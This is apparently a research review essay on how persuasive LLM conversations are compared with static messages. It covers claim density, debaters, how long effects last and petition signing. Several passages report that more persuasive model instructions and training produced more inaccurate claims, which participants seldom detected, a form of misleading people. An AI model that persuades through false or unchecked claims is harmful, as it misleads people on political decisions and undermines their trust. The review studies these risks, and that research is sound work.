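In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), Cima, Miaschi and colleagues used an LLM to answer toxic Reddit comments, testing 36 combinations of training and background information. Raters found some replies more persuasive when the model was given the preceding conversation and the commenter's earlier posts, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. These are again ratings. By contrast, in a field experiment that Cima and colleagues cite, Bär and colleagues sent AI-written replies to people who had posted hateful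 messages and found that contextualized replies could increase toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts.

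## Does a conversation persuade more than a single message?

Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn chat with GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a single generic message. Seven months later, a much larger British study in *Science* found a clear advantage for conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, while others discussed the issue with the same model. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it 3.60 points more. The conversations were about one and a half times as persuasive as the messages. The paper reports GPT-4o's gain as 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Hackenburg and colleagues write that their result "contrasts sharply" with recent smaller studies, citing the *PNAS* paper by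 Argyle and colleagues.

In line with Argyle and colleagues' results, *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that AI shifted opinions about as well with a static message as in a live exchange. However, people became significantly more confident in their opinions in every condition except the static AI message.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled results from many studies to compare the persuasiveness of AI and human communicators. They found that the gap between the two did not differ significantly between one-shot and interactive formats. This doesn't settle whether conversation persuades more than a single message, because if conversation helps people and AI equally, the gap will be the same in both formats, however much conversation helps.

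The meta-analysis is also small, with 12 comparisons from seven studies. The test of format used eight one-shot comparisons and four interactive ones, although the paper's list of studies has seven and five. Two of those five come from Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which the human competitor was a video, not a chat partner. When Hölbling and colleagues also took the model and subject area into account, interactive formats did much better than one-shot formats. They warn that this result may reflect overfitting, since their statistical model estimated five effects from 12 data points. These results don't show whether a chat with an AI persuades more than a message from the same AI.

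### Could the *PNAS* study have missed the advantage?

An increase of 41% to 52% would have added only about 1 to 2 points to GPT-4's effects in the *PNAS* study, which is close to the study's two detection thresholds of 1.5 and 2 points. If the true gain was 1.5 points, the study had an 80% chance of detecting it with the lower threshold and a little over 50% with the higher one.

This assumes that conversation multiplies the effect of a message. If conversation instead adds about 3 points regardless of the message's own effect, the *PNAS* experiments would almost certainly have detected the increase. The British results fit either pattern, because the two static messages had such similar effects.

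If the direct chat had a small advantage, it should usually have come out ahead in the estimates, even if the difference wasn't significant. Argyle and colleagues report no such lead. Limited sensitivity probably explains part of this, but I doubt it explains all of it.

### More conversation or more information?

A model can say more in a conversation than in a 200-word message. The conversation's advantage might therefore come from the extra information, with the back-and-forth adding little.

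Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% CI 0.23 to 0.38).

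Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, was one of the less effective instructions and did worse than the plain instruction. The weak motivational interviews in the *PNAS* study also relied on drawing people out.

These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomized the instructions, and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or structure. A later experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the amount of information more directly. Their AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. One condition limited it to the pace of elite human debaters, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, even though the number of turns barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4.

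Participants' ratings are consistent with this. The limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, but lowered ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat by only 6 or 7 points. The limits also cut the number of words and added delays, so the experiment didn't completely isolate the effect of claims. But when the team compared claims and words in the same analysis, claims were more closely associated with persuasion.

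The team can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which Petty and Cacioppo call the peripheral route to persuasion. If this explains the effect, a conversation can persuade more without making anyone think harder.

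If information is what persuades people, a chat that adds turns without adding facts may persuade little more than a single message. This could explain the *PNAS* result, but it is an inference, since the main text doesn't report how many claims GPT-4 made. In the direct chats GPT-4 was imitating ordinary citizens, who tend not to recite statistics, and in the motivational interviews it couldn't add arguments at all. Lin and colleagues also found that a chatbot in Canada was much less persuasive when it was barred from using facts, which fits this explanation. But the motivational interviews did move opinion on schools, so new facts can't be the only thing that persuades.

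It's also unclear whether extra information could account for the whole British advantage. At 0.30 points per claim, a gain of 2.94 points would take about ten more claims than the static message contained, and the average conversation in the study had only 5.6. But in the 2026 data, the first few claims counted for more than later ones, which suggests a different calculation. If the drop from 37 claims to 12 explains the whole loss of 4.2 points, each doubling in claims was worth about 2.6 points. A chat with twice as many claims as the static message would then gain about 2.6 of the 2.94 points.

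### Giving the chat and the text the same facts

A better test holds the information constant. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, did this with immigration, one of the two topics in the *PNAS* study. He tried to move Americans toward the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. One group of 277 people read a list of arguments, while another 287 chatted with GPT-4o, which had the same list. Polarization fell by roughly 10 percentage points in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

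People enjoyed the chat more and felt it addressed their concerns better. Neither reaction predicted opinion change once Walter accounted for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the information explanation well.

With groups of this size, Walter's experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.24 standard deviations or more, so it was no more sensitive than either *PNAS* study. The two groups also may not have received quite the same information, since readers saw the whole list, while GPT-4o may have used only some of it in a short chat. If so, the chat did as well with fewer arguments, and the back-and-forth may have compensated for the missing ones.

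Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, addressed this problem by using software to check which facts the chatbot had mentioned. Participants read an essay, chatted with the chatbot or played a text-based game about recycling or public transit, and each format covered the same five arguments and supporting facts. After the chat, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% after the essay. But 29% of each group said they were more likely to act.

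Only 14 people chatted and 14 read the essay, and they judged for themselves whether their views had changed. The experiment is far too small to overturn Walter's result, but it is a reason to keep the question open. A convincing test would use the fact-tracking software with thousands of participants and measure their opinions before and after.

### Other differences between the experiments

| | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues |
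|---|---|---|
| Models used to compare chat with text | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Topics | Immigration and schools in the US | A wide range of British policy issues |
| Length of chat | Exactly six turns, lasting a few minutes at most | Two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes |
| Side the AI took | Against the participant's own view | A preset position, whatever the participant thought |
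| Instructions for the chat | A list of tactics, and to imitate ordinary citizens | One of eight strategies, chosen at random |

The number of turns was similar, so it can't explain much. The British conversations did last longer, which left more time for arguments.

The choice of model could matter a great deal. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages but that they believed were the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a gap about as large as the advantage of conversation over a single message. GPT-4 may have been worse at using a conversation to persuade.

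The small American effects are more surprising because nobody in the *PNAS* study started on GPT-4's side. Those participants should have had more room to move. In the British study, people who began by disagreeing with the AI moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole. Americans' views on immigration and schools may be unusually firm, or GPT-4's arguments may have been weaker. The published comparisons can't separate these explanations, because no experiment has varied the model, topic and format together.

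### How persuasive are AI conversations now?

Lisa Argyle, the first author of the *PNAS* study, reviewed the British experiments and Lin and colleagues' election experiments in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Both teams found that AI conversations could move opinions on political issues by roughly 10 points. Argyle (2025) concluded that AI was "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader" on the average political issue. She noted that people's views of well-known candidates were harder to shift. She doesn't discuss why conversation beat static text in Britain but not in her own experiments.

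Later evidence contradicts the "not superhuman" part, at least for text chat. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI moved opinion by about 13 to 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

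The team then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could have been due to chance. They did no better than the AI limited to human length and speed. These experiments compared AI chats with human chats, so they show how persuasive a conversation with AI can be, but not how much the back-and-forth contributes.

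Most of a conversation's persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

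The AI kept 14% of its original effect, while the human persuaders kept 5%. Under the elaboration likelihood model, one would expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid replies gave people little time to think. But people may have kept thinking after the chat ended, and the experiment didn't measure how much they thought.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The share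 fell similarly for GPT-4.5.

Training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the team used a reward model to choose replies, open-source models became 2.32 points more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy rate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the study's most persuasive conversations, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

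False claims don't seem to be what makes these models persuasive. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely arise because a model instructed to produce many facts runs short of good ones. People may not notice them, however. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

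Argyle sees fabricated information as the main danger, and calls political decisions based on it a fundamental threat to democratic legitimacy. She is less worried about personalization because it adds so little to persuasion. Her concern about fabrication applies to static messages too, but a conversation gives a model more opportunities to say something false.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

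An AI that is better at changing opinions isn't necessarily better at changing what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. They also increased donations to the organizations behind the petitions.

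The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few combinations a moderate correlation is possible. The second study gave a clearer example. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for signatures, which they raised by 16.2 points. A mixture of strategies, including appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step, raised signatures by 23.7 points.

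Information about what a donation achieves may work better than information about an issue. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had Claude explain what gifts to Save the Children accomplish, people gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional fundraisers raised giving by less than 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

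The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause, while the changes in attitude came mainly from people who didn't. The *PNAS* experiments included no sympathizers, so they couldn't show whether a conversation is better than a single message at getting supporters to act. The petition studies couldn't show this either, because all of their persuasive messages were conversations.
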